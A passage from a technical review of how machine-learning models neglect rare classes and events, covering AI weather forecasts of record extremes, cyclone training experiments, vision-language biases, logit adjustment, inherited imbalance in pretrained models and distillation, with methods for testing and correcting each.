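Inspecting only the parts the model flags takes much less work than inspecting every part, but it measures only precision. To estimate recall, inspectors also have to look for faults among the parts the model passed. Suppose the model flags 500 of 100,000 parts, and inspectors find 60 faults among them. They then check a random 5,000 of the remaining 99,500 parts and find two more. This suggests that the model missed about 40 faults, for a recall of 60%. But because the sample contained only two faults, the model could plausibly have missed anywhere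 from about 5 to 144, which puts its recall anywhere from 29% to 93%.

### Calibration within the rare group

The tester should check calibration on parts selected using information available before the faults are known, such as all parts that show the sensor pattern. Even a perfect model fails a check on only the parts that turned out to be faulty, because the observed fault frequency in that group is 100%, while the correct probability for a part with the sensor pattern was only 9.1%.

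To get the number of faults the model predicts for the group, we add up its probabilities for the parts in it. Among 20,000 parts, about 110 show the pattern, and about ten of those are faulty. A model that took its fault rate from the other factory gives each of the 110 a 1.0% probability of being faulty, so it predicts about one fault. If that rate were right, the chance of finding ten or more faults would be less than one in a million.

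The same 20,000 parts are therefore enough to reveal a ninefold error in the probabilities, even though they leave recall very uncertain, but they are not enough to reveal a small error. A model that gave each part a 7% chance of being faulty would predict about eight faults, and chance could easily explain the difference between eight and ten.

This check also helps to find the cause of the neglect. If the predicted and observed numbers agree but the system still lets most faulty parts through, the probabilities are sound. The cause may then be the rule that turns them into a decision, or the evidence may be too weak to separate faulty parts from good ones. For systems that give a list of possible answers instead of one, testers measure coverage, which a later section explains.

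### Comparing with a model trained without transfer

To test whether transfer caused low recall, a developer can train a second model with the same design on the same target data, starting from random weights. This comparison is needed because a model with no transferred knowledge might do worse. Both models need equally careful tuning, and each needs several training runs because results for rare classes can vary a lot between runs. If only the pretrained model misses certain faults, transfer is the likely cause. If both models miss them, the likely causes are a shortage of examples, the loss function or the measurements.

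The tester should run both models on the same parts, so that they can count the faults that only one model finds. In a test with 20 faults, there may be only a handful of these. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that finds such a fault. Even if the same model finds all of them, there must be at least six before the chance of such a lopsided result falls below 5%.

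Comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch measures the net effect of transfer. Pretraining might teach a model to recognise cracks but also lead it to expect too few of them, and a model trained from scratch on little data would lack both the skill and the bias. A developer who controls the pretraining can separate these two effects by repeating it with more or fewer rare events in the source data. Most developers cannot do this because they start from a model that another company trained.

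### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides some of the largest tests of how models handle rare events. Most AI weather models use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to learn how the atmosphere changes over six or twelve hours. They then apply that step repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the motion of the air.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares physics-based and AI models on record-breaking weather. It counts a value in the test year as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up about 0.09% of all the temperatures in the test, close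 to the fault rate in the factory example. But one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer independent events than records.

A fixed rule mattered because studies of single events had given conflicting results. In a 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than the leading physics-based model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

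The study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi), along with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES for most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts.

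The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each model's forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in its training data. HRES's errors grew much less with that margin for heat and wind records, and stayed nearly constant for cold records. The AI models also forecast too few records, so their recall was low. GraphCast's 2020 forecasts came from a version trained on data up to 2019, which may have included values as extreme as some of the records, but it still did worse than HRES.

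### The forecaster's dilemma

Measuring errors only on record-breaking days can make a bad forecast look good. In the earlier rainfall example, a model that forecasts 100 mm every day has no error on the wet days, although it is wrong on 99 days out of 100. The 1 mm forecast, which is the best under squared error, is 99 mm too low on every wet day. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

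Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and added measures that count false alarms. They compared the models' precision at equal recall, raising or lowering each model's forecasts by a range of amounts to trace the whole precision-recall curve. HRES still did better, including when they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was still unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested were each trained to minimise squared error, so their single forecast is an average of many possible days, like the 1 mm of rain, and is rarely as extreme as real weather can be. HRES can produce such extremes because it simulates one possible course of the weather.

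Zhang and colleagues raised all of a model's forecasts, which should undo part of this flattening. But they assumed the same spread of outcomes throughout a month, whereas forecasts are more certain on some days than others.

To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues tested models that produce an ensemble of possible outcomes: FGN and the operational GenCast, the two models in the earlier cyclone example. They compared these with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 simulations, and with a version of that ensemble that had a statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022 and again defined records by the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017.

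| Measure for heat records | Physics-based ensemble | Physics-based, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records divided by predicted records | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The ranges in the first row cover lead times from 12 to 120 hours, and the other two rows are for forecasts three days ahead. The second row is the calibration check from the factory example, where 1 means the model predicted the right number of events. The physics-based ensemble predicted too few records, and the correction made it predict too many. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 for none. It includes days without records, so a model can't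 improve it just by forecasting heat all the time.

On record days, the ensemble average was typically off by 1.4 to 2.9°C for the AI models and the corrected ensemble, and by 2.8 to 4.1°C for the uncorrected ensemble. These figures are easier to picture, but they are subject to the forecaster's dilemma.

For heat, then, much of the apparent neglect seems to come from forecasts that give only an average. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one variable, and they do not rule out that AI models struggle to extrapolate. Zhang and Engelke suspect that the models do struggle. According to Physics World (2026), Zhang and Engelke are now testing probabilistic models as well.

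### What counts as a record

The result also depends on which data the tester treats as truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES-fc0, the starting conditions of the HRES forecasts. HRES-fc0 contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models no longer had a consistent lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score when forecasting records three days ahead.

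Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the AI models. FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84 hours. But 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses must come from comparing a single station with the average over a grid cell many kilometres wide, but the AI models still gave little warning of many local records.

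Good results for heat also do not carry over to every extreme. In a study of 178 tropical cyclones, Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast scored better around cyclones than FourCastNet 3, another probabilistic AI model, but underestimated peak winds more at short and medium lead times. A single score for the area around a storm can therefore hide an error in the winds that do the damage. The study included only storms that had formed, so it could measure whether a model found them but not how often it predicted storms that never formed.

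An average over many storms can also hide poor forecasts of a rare transition. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 and found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models overall but did worse than they did on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

These studies show that AI weather models can neglect rare events, but they do not isolate the effect of transfer. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were trained only on ERA5, so one dataset could not outweigh another. FGN and the operational GenCast were fine-tuned, but neither Wessel and colleagues nor Chalumeau and colleagues compared them with the same models trained on HRES-fc0 alone.

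The two studies found different effects of fine-tuning. After it, FGN and GenCast gave fairly high probabilities to heat records that appear only in HRES-fc0, so the new data had clearly changed their temperature forecasts. Their cyclone winds stayed closer to ERA5. This may be because the two datasets differ in temperature every day, especially over mountains, while strong cyclones are rare, so fine-tuning had far more examples from which to correct the temperatures. Neither study tested this explanation.

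### Training without strong cyclones

An experiment that changes the training data can give firmer evidence of cause. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones from the training data for FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, and tested whether it could still forecast the strongest ones.

Each training example is a snapshot of the whole atmosphere. Sun and colleagues removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to a Category 3 storm or stronger. This removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they made a training set of the same size that kept all the strong storms and left out other snapshots at random. They trained five models on each set, starting from random weights because a pretrained FourCastNet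 would already have learned from the storms.

The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Models trained on the full data or the control set forecast the cyclones' strengthening fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. Models trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast began with an already strong storm, these models predicted that it would weaken.

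Almost all forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 reached a pressure below 970 hectopascals when the training data included strong storms. Without those storms, every forecast stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, which would have suggested a moderate Category 3 storm.

The ordinary scores did not reveal this failure. All three groups of models did about equally well on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of the strongest ones. The control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. Each group made 5,100 forecasts, but these covered only 20 storms, so the evidence is narrower than the number of forecasts suggests. It also concerns one older model. Sun and colleagues expect newer ones to share the weakness but call this speculative.

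The experiment changes the rare events in the training data and keeps the model the same, much as a test of transfer would. But all the models started from random weights and learned from one archive, so the experiment shows the effect of having no examples, not the effect of transfer. A model with no examples of an event can fail even when no transferred knowledge biases it towards common cases.

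### Learning from other regions and from simulations

A model can learn about a type of event from other regions even if its training data has no examples from the region being tested. Sun and colleagues also trained models without strong cyclones from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models did much better on the strongest storms in that region than models trained without any strong cyclones. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on everything.

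The examples had to be of tropical cyclones. The training data contained many storms from outside the tropics, which often reach equally low pressures, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, while the other storms get theirs from temperature differences between air masses, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

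Dubai's rain in April 2024 also supports the idea that models can learn about extremes from other regions. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted it well, although it was nearly twice the highest amount for the region in GraphCast's training data. Learning from other regions may also help explain why the probabilistic models did well on record heat. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in many other places, whereas the cyclone experiment removed comparable storms from the whole world.

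If no region has examples, a physics-based model can simulate some. According to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans. The release doesn't quantify the improvement, so it is unclear how much five cases help and for which events.

Simulating extreme weather events is difficult because an accurate physics-based model is slow and almost all of its runs produce ordinary weather. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* describes how rare-event sampling can concentrate computing time on the runs most likely to end in an extreme. A fast AI model estimates which runs those are, and the physics-based model then simulates them. Hakim and Agrawal suggest their altered hurricanes as another source of training data.

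After simulated extreme storms are added to the training data, the model needs a new test on real storms it was not trained on. The additions make strong storms more common in the training data than in the world, so the model may predict them too often. The test should therefore count false alarms as well as storms found, because a model that predicted that every tropical storm would become a Category 5 would have perfect recall for Category 5 storms.

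### Pictures that contradict what a model has learned

The evidence for extreme weather is often weak until shortly before it arrives, which makes it hard to tell a model's neglect of rare events from justified uncertainty. An image can remove this ambiguity by showing the rare case clearly. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, have learned from huge numbers of pictures and descriptions in which dogs have four legs. A tester can show such a model a picture of a dog with five clearly visible legs and ask how many legs the dog has.

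*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) includes a test of this kind. It uses pictures of 91 well-known animals, each with one extra leg, so the 23 birds have three legs and the 68 mammals have five. Each picture comes in three sizes (384, 768 and 1,152 pixels), for a total of 273 images. Comparing the sizes shows whether wrong answers come from too little detail, but three sizes of one picture are not independent tests. If a model counted correctly for about half of the 91 animals, the 95% interval would extend about ten percentage points either way. Treating all 273 images as independent would wrongly shrink this to about six.

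A wrong count can come from reliance on prior knowledge or from poor counting, and pairing each altered picture with the original helps to separate the two. A model that answers "four" for both the normal dog and the five-legged one has probably relied on prior knowledge of dogs. If it answers "six" for the altered dog and "three" for the normal one, it probably can't count legs reliably. A tester should therefore record the wrong answers as well as the share that are right.

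Testing on both original and altered pictures also helps catch a model that has learned to expect trick questions. Such a model could answer "five" for every dog and score perfectly on the altered pictures, but it would fail on the original ones. TailWorld, described in the next section, uses paired futures in a similar way.

Answering "four" can still be reasonable if the picture is unclear. If only one dog in a million has five legs, Bayes' rule favours "five" only when the image is at least a million times as likely to come from a five-legged dog as from a four-legged one. A sharp, unobstructed view easily provides that much evidence, but a blurred shape behind the hind legs may not. The tester can check whether the evidence is strong enough by asking people to count the legs in the same pictures.

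A model without pretraining could not understand the question, so the usual comparison without transfer is impossible. Instead, the tester can remove the cues that identify the animal, for example by cropping out its head and body so that only the legs remain. If the model then counts five legs, it could already see them in the full picture, and recognising the dog led it to the wrong answer. If it still counts four, the error may lie in how it processes the image, and reminding it that some dogs have five legs is unlikely to help.

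## Correcting a known preference for common cases

If tests show that a model can recognise a rare event but too often scores it below common ones, the first remedy to try is removing the effect of training frequency from its scores. The usual method, logit adjustment, subtracts a fixed amount from each class's score, based on how often that class occurred in training. The developer has to know these frequencies but doesn't need to retrain the model or estimate its uncertainty.

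### Deriving logit adjustment

Let x be an input, such as a sensor reading, and let y be a class. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a well-trained classifier gives to y is proportional to two factors:

P_train(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P_train(y)

The first factor is how likely the input is within that class, and the second is the class's share of the training data. Suppose each class looks the same in use as it did in training, and only the shares differ. Dividing by the old share and multiplying by the new one then gives the right probability for the new setting:

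P_use(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) × P_use(y) / P_train(y)

A classifier's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities, apart from a constant that all classes share. On that scale, division becomes subtraction:

adjusted logit = z_y − log P_train(y) + log P_use(y)

If every class is equally common in use, the last term is the same for all of them and can be dropped. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this shorter form and shows that it minimises the balanced error, which is the average of each class's error rate, so a class with five examples counts as much as one with five thousand.

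In the factory where 1 part in 1,000 fails, a good model gives a part with the suspicious sensor pattern a 9.1% chance of being faulty. The table shows the short form of the adjustment for that part, using natural logarithms.

| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before adjustment | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Logit | −0.10 | −2.40 |
| Log of the training share | −0.00 | −6.91 |
| Adjusted logit | −0.09 | 4.51 |
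| Probability after adjustment | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The most likely answer changes from "no fault" to "fault". The pattern is 100 times more likely in a faulty part than in a sound one, and the adjustment leaves only this likelihood ratio, so the adjusted odds of a fault are 100 to 1.

### When the adjustment spoils calibration

The 99% figure is correct for a test set in which half the parts are faulty, but in the factory only 9.1% of parts with the pattern are faulty. Researchers usually test image classifiers on balanced sets, where the short form is the right correction. Using it on a real production line makes a calibrated model overestimate how likely faults are.

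The adjustment can still be useful on the line as a decision rule. It flags every part whose original fault probability is above 0.1%. That would minimize costs if a missed fault cost 999 times as much as an unnecessary inspection. With the cost ratio of 20 used earlier, the threshold should be 4.8%. A weaker sensor reading, five times more likely with a fault than without one, gives a fault probability of 0.5%. The balanced adjustment raises this to 83% and flags the part, although inspecting such parts would cost more than it saves on average. When the costs are known, it is simpler to leave the probabilities alone and change the threshold.

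If the fault rate where the model is used differs from the one in training, the full formula improves calibration. The model from the other factory learned a rate of 1 in 10,000 and gives parts with the pattern a 1.0% chance of being faulty. Replacing the old rate with the local one multiplies the odds by about ten and gives the correct 9.1%. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes LADE, a method of this kind that uses the class shares of the test data, so it also works when the test data are imbalanced.

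### Choosing the strength and avoiding a double correction

Many developers multiply the subtracted term by a strength τ (tau):

adjusted logit = z_y − τ log P_train(y)

Setting τ = 0 changes nothing, and τ = 1 removes the training frequency completely. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies this formula to photographs of snakes, with 6,472 images of the most common species and five of the rarest. The rarest species gains 7.2 logits relative to the most common one at τ = 1, and 3.6 at τ = 0.5. The competition scored both recall and precision for each species, so a correction that found every rare snake but also raised many false alarms would have scored badly.

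Developers can also build the correction into training by adding τ log P_train(y) to each logit inside the loss. The added term accounts for how common each class is, so the network's own logits only have to account for the rest. They leave the term out when the model is in use. The snake paper treats the two versions as alternatives.

Using two corrections at once can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tests an image-augmentation method with balanced sampling, which shows the model each class equally often, with logit adjustment, and with both. The data were CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small images in 100 classes, thinned out so that the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%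 and overall from 47.2% to 45.0%. Balanced sampling had already removed the difference in frequency, so adjusting the logits for it as well amounted to assuming that the rarest classes would be the most common in the test.

One safeguard is to measure the model's actual preference and correct for that. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this preference by averaging the probabilities the model gives each class over many inputs. The correction improved six existing methods by 0.22 to 1.48 percentage points on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed collection of everyday images. It improved another six by 0.41 to 1.67 points on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Many of these methods already corrected for imbalance, which may be why most of the gains were small.

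### When rare cases look different in use

Logit adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this often fails for rare classes, because a few examples can't represent the whole class. Suppose all 20 cracked parts in the training data came from one worn tool, which leaves short cracks near the edge. Cracks from another cause may run through the middle, and a model may give those parts almost no chance of being cracked. Raising the score for "cracked" by the same amount for every part will catch more edge cracks and cause more false alarms, but may still miss the cracks through the middle.

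In *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025) found this problem in CLIP, an image-text model. They fed written descriptions of the classes into CLIP's image encoder, which helped common classes more than rare ones even though they trained with a logit-adjusted loss. They attribute this to a mismatch between the few training images of rare classes and the full range of such images in the test set, and they add a term to the loss to compensate.

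### Imbalance inherited in the weights

A fine-tuned model can inherit a preference for common cases from pretraining and can also learn one from the fine-tuning data. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined both together. They call the imbalance in the fine-tuning data "data imbalance" and the imbalance that pretraining left in the weights "parameter imbalance".

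The researchers used CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, three models of the same design, each pretrained on a different collection of images and captions. They froze the pretrained weights and trained small added modules on ImageNet-LT, Places365-LT (photographs of 365 kinds of place) and iNaturalist 2018. The largest class in Places365-LT has 4,980 images and the smallest has five. The test sets for ImageNet-LT and Places365-LT had the same number of images in every class.

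Without fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on a class had little to do with how rare that class was in the new data. CLIP scored 45.5% on the rarest classes in Places365-LT and 36.6% on the most common. The three models also did well on different classes. CLIP's accuracy on a Places365-LT class differed from OpenCLIP's by an average of 10.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning both on the same images reduced this difference to 3.2 points.

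Chen and colleagues didn't know how often each class appeared in pretraining, so they estimated the frequencies with a method from *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023). It searches for the class shares that, when subtracted from the pretrained model's logits, give the lowest loss on labelled validation images. If subtracting a small share for "dog" improves the predictions, the model was giving dogs too little probability, and the method treats dogs as rare in pretraining. In CLIP's pretraining, the most common Places365-LT class was an estimated 57.5 times as common as the rarest.

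The generalised adjustment then corrects the original and fine-tuned models separately and adds their logits:

combined logit = (original logit − log estimated pretraining share) + (fine-tuned logit − log fine-tuning share)

The table gives accuracy for CLIP, first with only the fine-tuned part of this formula and then with both parts.

| Dataset and correction | Common in fine-tuning data | Rare in fine-tuning data | Common in pretraining (estimated) | Rare in pretraining (estimated) |
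|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, fine-tuned part | 79.7% | 73.3% | 88.1% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet-LT, both parts | 79.8% | 74.1% | 88.3% | 65.3% |
| Places365-LT, fine-tuned part | 50.4% | 52.2% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Places365-LT, both parts | 51.2% | 53.3% | 69.1% | 35.9% |

Logit adjustment largely corrected for the data imbalance. On Places365-LT, classes with fewer than 20 fine-tuning images did slightly better than those with more than 100. The parameter imbalance remained, with a gap of about 23 points on ImageNet-LT and more than 30 on Places365-LT. Adding the correction for pretraining frequency improved overall accuracy by less than half a point on each dataset and did not improve accuracy on the classes that were rare in pretraining.

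Building both corrections into the training loss gave 77.10% overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT, almost the same as the 77.06% from ordinary logit adjustment during training.

Classes that were rare in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data performed worst. Ordinary logit adjustment also lowered accuracy on classes that were common in the fine-tuning data but rare in pretraining, compared with training without it. A developer who grouped classes only by their fine-tuning counts would see the gap between rare and common classes narrow but miss this loss.

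### Is the inherited gap really about frequency?

Part of the pretraining gap comes from how Chen and colleagues formed the groups. They counted a class as rare in pretraining if CLIP gave it too little probability, but CLIP will tend to misclassify images of such a class even if it wasn't rare, since it may simply be hard to recognise. To check this, they trained an older type of network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet-LT from random weights and put the classes in the same order. Its accuracy didn't decline towards the classes that were supposedly rare in pretraining, which suggests that they aren't just harder. The check isn't decisive, because ResNet-50 differs from CLIP in design as well as in pretraining.

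In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied which classes were rare by cutting down the full Places365 collection in three ways. They fine-tuned on each version and tested on the same balanced images. Average accuracy was 53.6% when the fine-tuning data were balanced, 50.8% when the same classes were rare in both stages, and 51.2% when classes rare in pretraining were common in fine-tuning. Extra examples of classes that were rare in pretraining may help, but the 0.4-point difference between the last two results is small.

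The features better explain why subtraction fails. Chen and colleagues classified images by the labels of the training images with the most similar features, which tests the features without the final classifier. On the rarest classes in ImageNet-LT, accuracy was 66.1% for a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 66.4% for one trained with logit adjustment. The adjustment had hardly changed the features, so most of its benefit must come from the final classifier. Changing a class's score can't make up for parts of the class that the model didn't learn to represent in pretraining.

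### Combining three pretrained models

Chen and colleagues think pretraining on few examples leaves a model with an incomplete picture of a class. In one case, the fine-tuned OpenCLIP focused on a dog's head and MetaCLIP on its body. OpenCLIP became less confident when something hid the head.

They describe the incomplete picture as a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the image features a model uses and the label it predicts. The standard remedy in causal inference is the backdoor adjustment, which averages predictions over the possible values of the confounder. Nobody can list every incomplete picture of a dog, so they used the three pretrained models as stand-ins:

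P(y | do(x)) ≈ ⅓ [P_CLIP(y | x) + P_OpenCLIP(y | x) + P_MetaCLIP(y | x)]

The notation do(x) marks an estimate of the effect of the image itself rather than a correlation. In practice, a developer fine-tunes each model with logit adjustment and averages the results. The next table compares this with LIFT, a leading way to fine-tune CLIP for long-tailed data.

| Dataset | LIFT, rare classes | Three models, rare classes | LIFT, all classes | Three models, all classes |
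|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 71.5% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Places365-LT | 50.5% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 81.1% | 82.4% | 79.1% | 82.0% |

Chen and colleagues report an average gain of about 1.67 percentage points per dataset over the best earlier methods. On ImageNet-LT, rare classes gained the most, but on iNaturalist 2018 the most common classes gained far more, rising from 72.4% to 82.3%.

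On Places365-LT, classes rare in pretraining gained 1.3 to 1.5 points over ordinary logit adjustment, a modest improvement compared with a gap of about 30 points. The method also needs about three times as much computation as a single model.

The accuracy gains alone do not confirm the causal explanation. Averaging several models often improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel, even when all the models learned from the same data. Comparing the three models with three copies of CLIP, fine-tuned from different random starts, would show how much variety in pretraining contributes.

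### How distillation passes on a teacher's errors

A student model can inherit a preference for common classes without ever using the teacher's weights. In standard distillation, the student learns partly from the true labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities:

student loss = (1 − α) × loss on the label + α × loss on the teacher's probabilities

The mixing weight α (alpha) sets how much weight the teacher's prediction gets in the student's target. Suppose a teacher gives a cracked part a 1% chance of being cracked. With α = 0.5, the student's target for that part is 50.5%, halfway between the label (100%) and the teacher's estimate (1%). With α = 0.9, the target is 10.9%, so the student learns that the part is probably sound.

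*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021), an early study of the problem, compared students trained with and without a teacher. In most tests the teacher and student had the same design, so a smaller network couldn't explain a loss in accuracy. On ImageNet, a large balanced collection with 1,000 classes, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points.

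On the balanced version of CIFAR-100, distillation improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst class. On the long-tailed version, CIFAR-100-LT, it raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%.

But on CIFAR-10-LT the hardest class improved from 60.3% to 64.7%, even though the ratio between the largest and smallest classes is also 100 to 1. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100, so its smallest class still had about 50 training images after thinning, compared with about five in CIFAR-100-LT. Fifty images are enough for a teacher model to learn something useful and pass it on to the student.

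The harm seems to come from the teacher's confident mistakes. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100-LT classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and measured the teacher's margin, which is the probability it gives the true class minus the highest probability it gives any other. The average margin was negative in five groups, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups.

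Their remedy, AdaAlpha, gives each class its own α. It measures on held-out examples how far the teacher's probability for the true class exceeds its average probability for the other classes. If the difference is negative, AdaAlpha sets α to zero, and the student learns that class from labels alone. On CIFAR-100-LT, this raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%. On ImageNet-LT, it didn't help the 100 worst classes, which stayed at 1.1%, below the 1.4% of a student trained without a teacher. Lukasik and colleagues also had to set aside half the examples in the smallest classes to measure the teacher's reliability, which left fewer for training.

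Distillation can change which classes a model handles well even if the data are balanced. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) reports that it significantly affected up to 41% of classes. The researchers trained five copies of each model and tested whether a class's accuracy had changed relative to overall accuracy. At their 5% significance threshold, chance alone would flag about five classes in 100. They found five to nine affected classes when they compared distilled and ordinary ResNet-20 students on CIFAR-100, which is weak evidence. The ImageNet results are more convincing, because 77 to 212 of 1,000 classes were affected in one comparison. An affected class may have improved or got worse, so developers should compare the accuracy of each important rare class before and after distillation.

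### Rebalancing a biased teacher

Instead of ignoring the teacher on rare classes, a developer can correct its probabilities before the student learns from them. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, divides the classes into a head group with the most images, a medium group and a tail group with the fewest. The usual distillation loss then splits exactly into two parts:

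loss = D(groups) + p_head D(head) + p_medium D(medium) + p_tail D(tail)

Here D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. D(groups) compares the total probabilities they assign to each of the three groups, while D(tail) compares how they divide probability among the tail classes. The weight p_tail is the total probability that the teacher assigns to the tail. If the teacher is biased toward common classes, p_tail is too low. The student then copies this low total, and it also learns less about the differences between tail classes because D(tail) has less weight.

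In one batch of long-tailed CIFAR-100 images, the teacher's probabilities summed to 27.88 for the head, 19.28 for the medium group and 16.83 for the tail. Kim's method, LTKD, multiplies each group's probability by a factor that makes the three sums equal. The factors for this batch are 0.77, 1.11 and 1.27. LTKD then rescales each image's probabilities to add up to one. If the teacher gives an image 50% for the head, 30% for the medium group and 20% for the tail, the student's target becomes about 40%, 34% and 26%. The method is close to logit adjustment by the model's own average predictions, applied to groups instead of classes.

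LTKD also replaces the weights p_head, p_medium and p_tail with the same constant, so the student learns as much from differences within the tail as within the head. The table shows results for pairs in which a large ResNet teaches a smaller one.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-100-LT, 100 to 1 | TinyImageNet-LT, 100 to 1 | ImageNet-LT, 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, tail classes | 15.3% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
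| Student without a teacher, tail classes | 13.4% | 4.7% | 40.0% |
| Standard distillation, tail classes | – | 3.4% | 41.7% |
| LTKD, tail classes | 27.2% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| LTKD, all classes | 51.1% | 36.2% | 60.8% |

Standard distillation lowered accuracy on rare classes in TinyImageNet-LT, a smaller version of ImageNet, but raised it in ImageNet-LT, where the imbalance was milder and the teacher was much more accurate on rare classes. On all three datasets, LTKD was more accurate on rare classes than both the undistilled student and the teacher. The best competing distillation method reached only 15.1% accuracy on rare classes in CIFAR-100-LT.

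Both changes contributed. In a test on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 20 to 1, standard distillation scored 36.8% on the tail classes. Correcting the group totals without teaching the differences within groups gave 40.5%, and equalising the weights without matching the group totals gave 42.3%. Both changes together gave 49.7%.

The competing methods in these tables don't correct for class frequency, and the test sets are balanced. Some of LTKD's lead may therefore come from a shift towards rare classes that simple logit adjustment of the student would also provide. But if the tail classes are also rare in use, a student that learned from equalised totals will predict them too often.

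### TailWorld: two futures from one starting point

The same conflict between frequency and evidence arises in world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a physical scene will develop. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a test called TailWorld, in which the rare event is an unusual rule of motion. The 2D scenes contain a disc and a movable pillar, and the 3D scenes contain a sphere and a movable cylinder. The rule sets the bounciness of collisions, the objects' relative mass, or both. The objects look the same under every rule, so only their motion shows which rule applies.

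The model first receives a demonstration in which the objects collide. It then receives half a second of a new scene under the same rule, with different starting positions and speeds, and predicts the next five seconds. Nothing collides in that half-second, so it contains no evidence of the rule.

Xiao and colleagues simulated each new scene twice from the same starting point, once under the demonstrated rule and once under a rule common in training. If the model's prediction follows the second simulation after a collision, the model has neglected the demonstration in favour of the rule more common in training. A prediction far from both simulations would instead suggest that the model predicts physics poorly.

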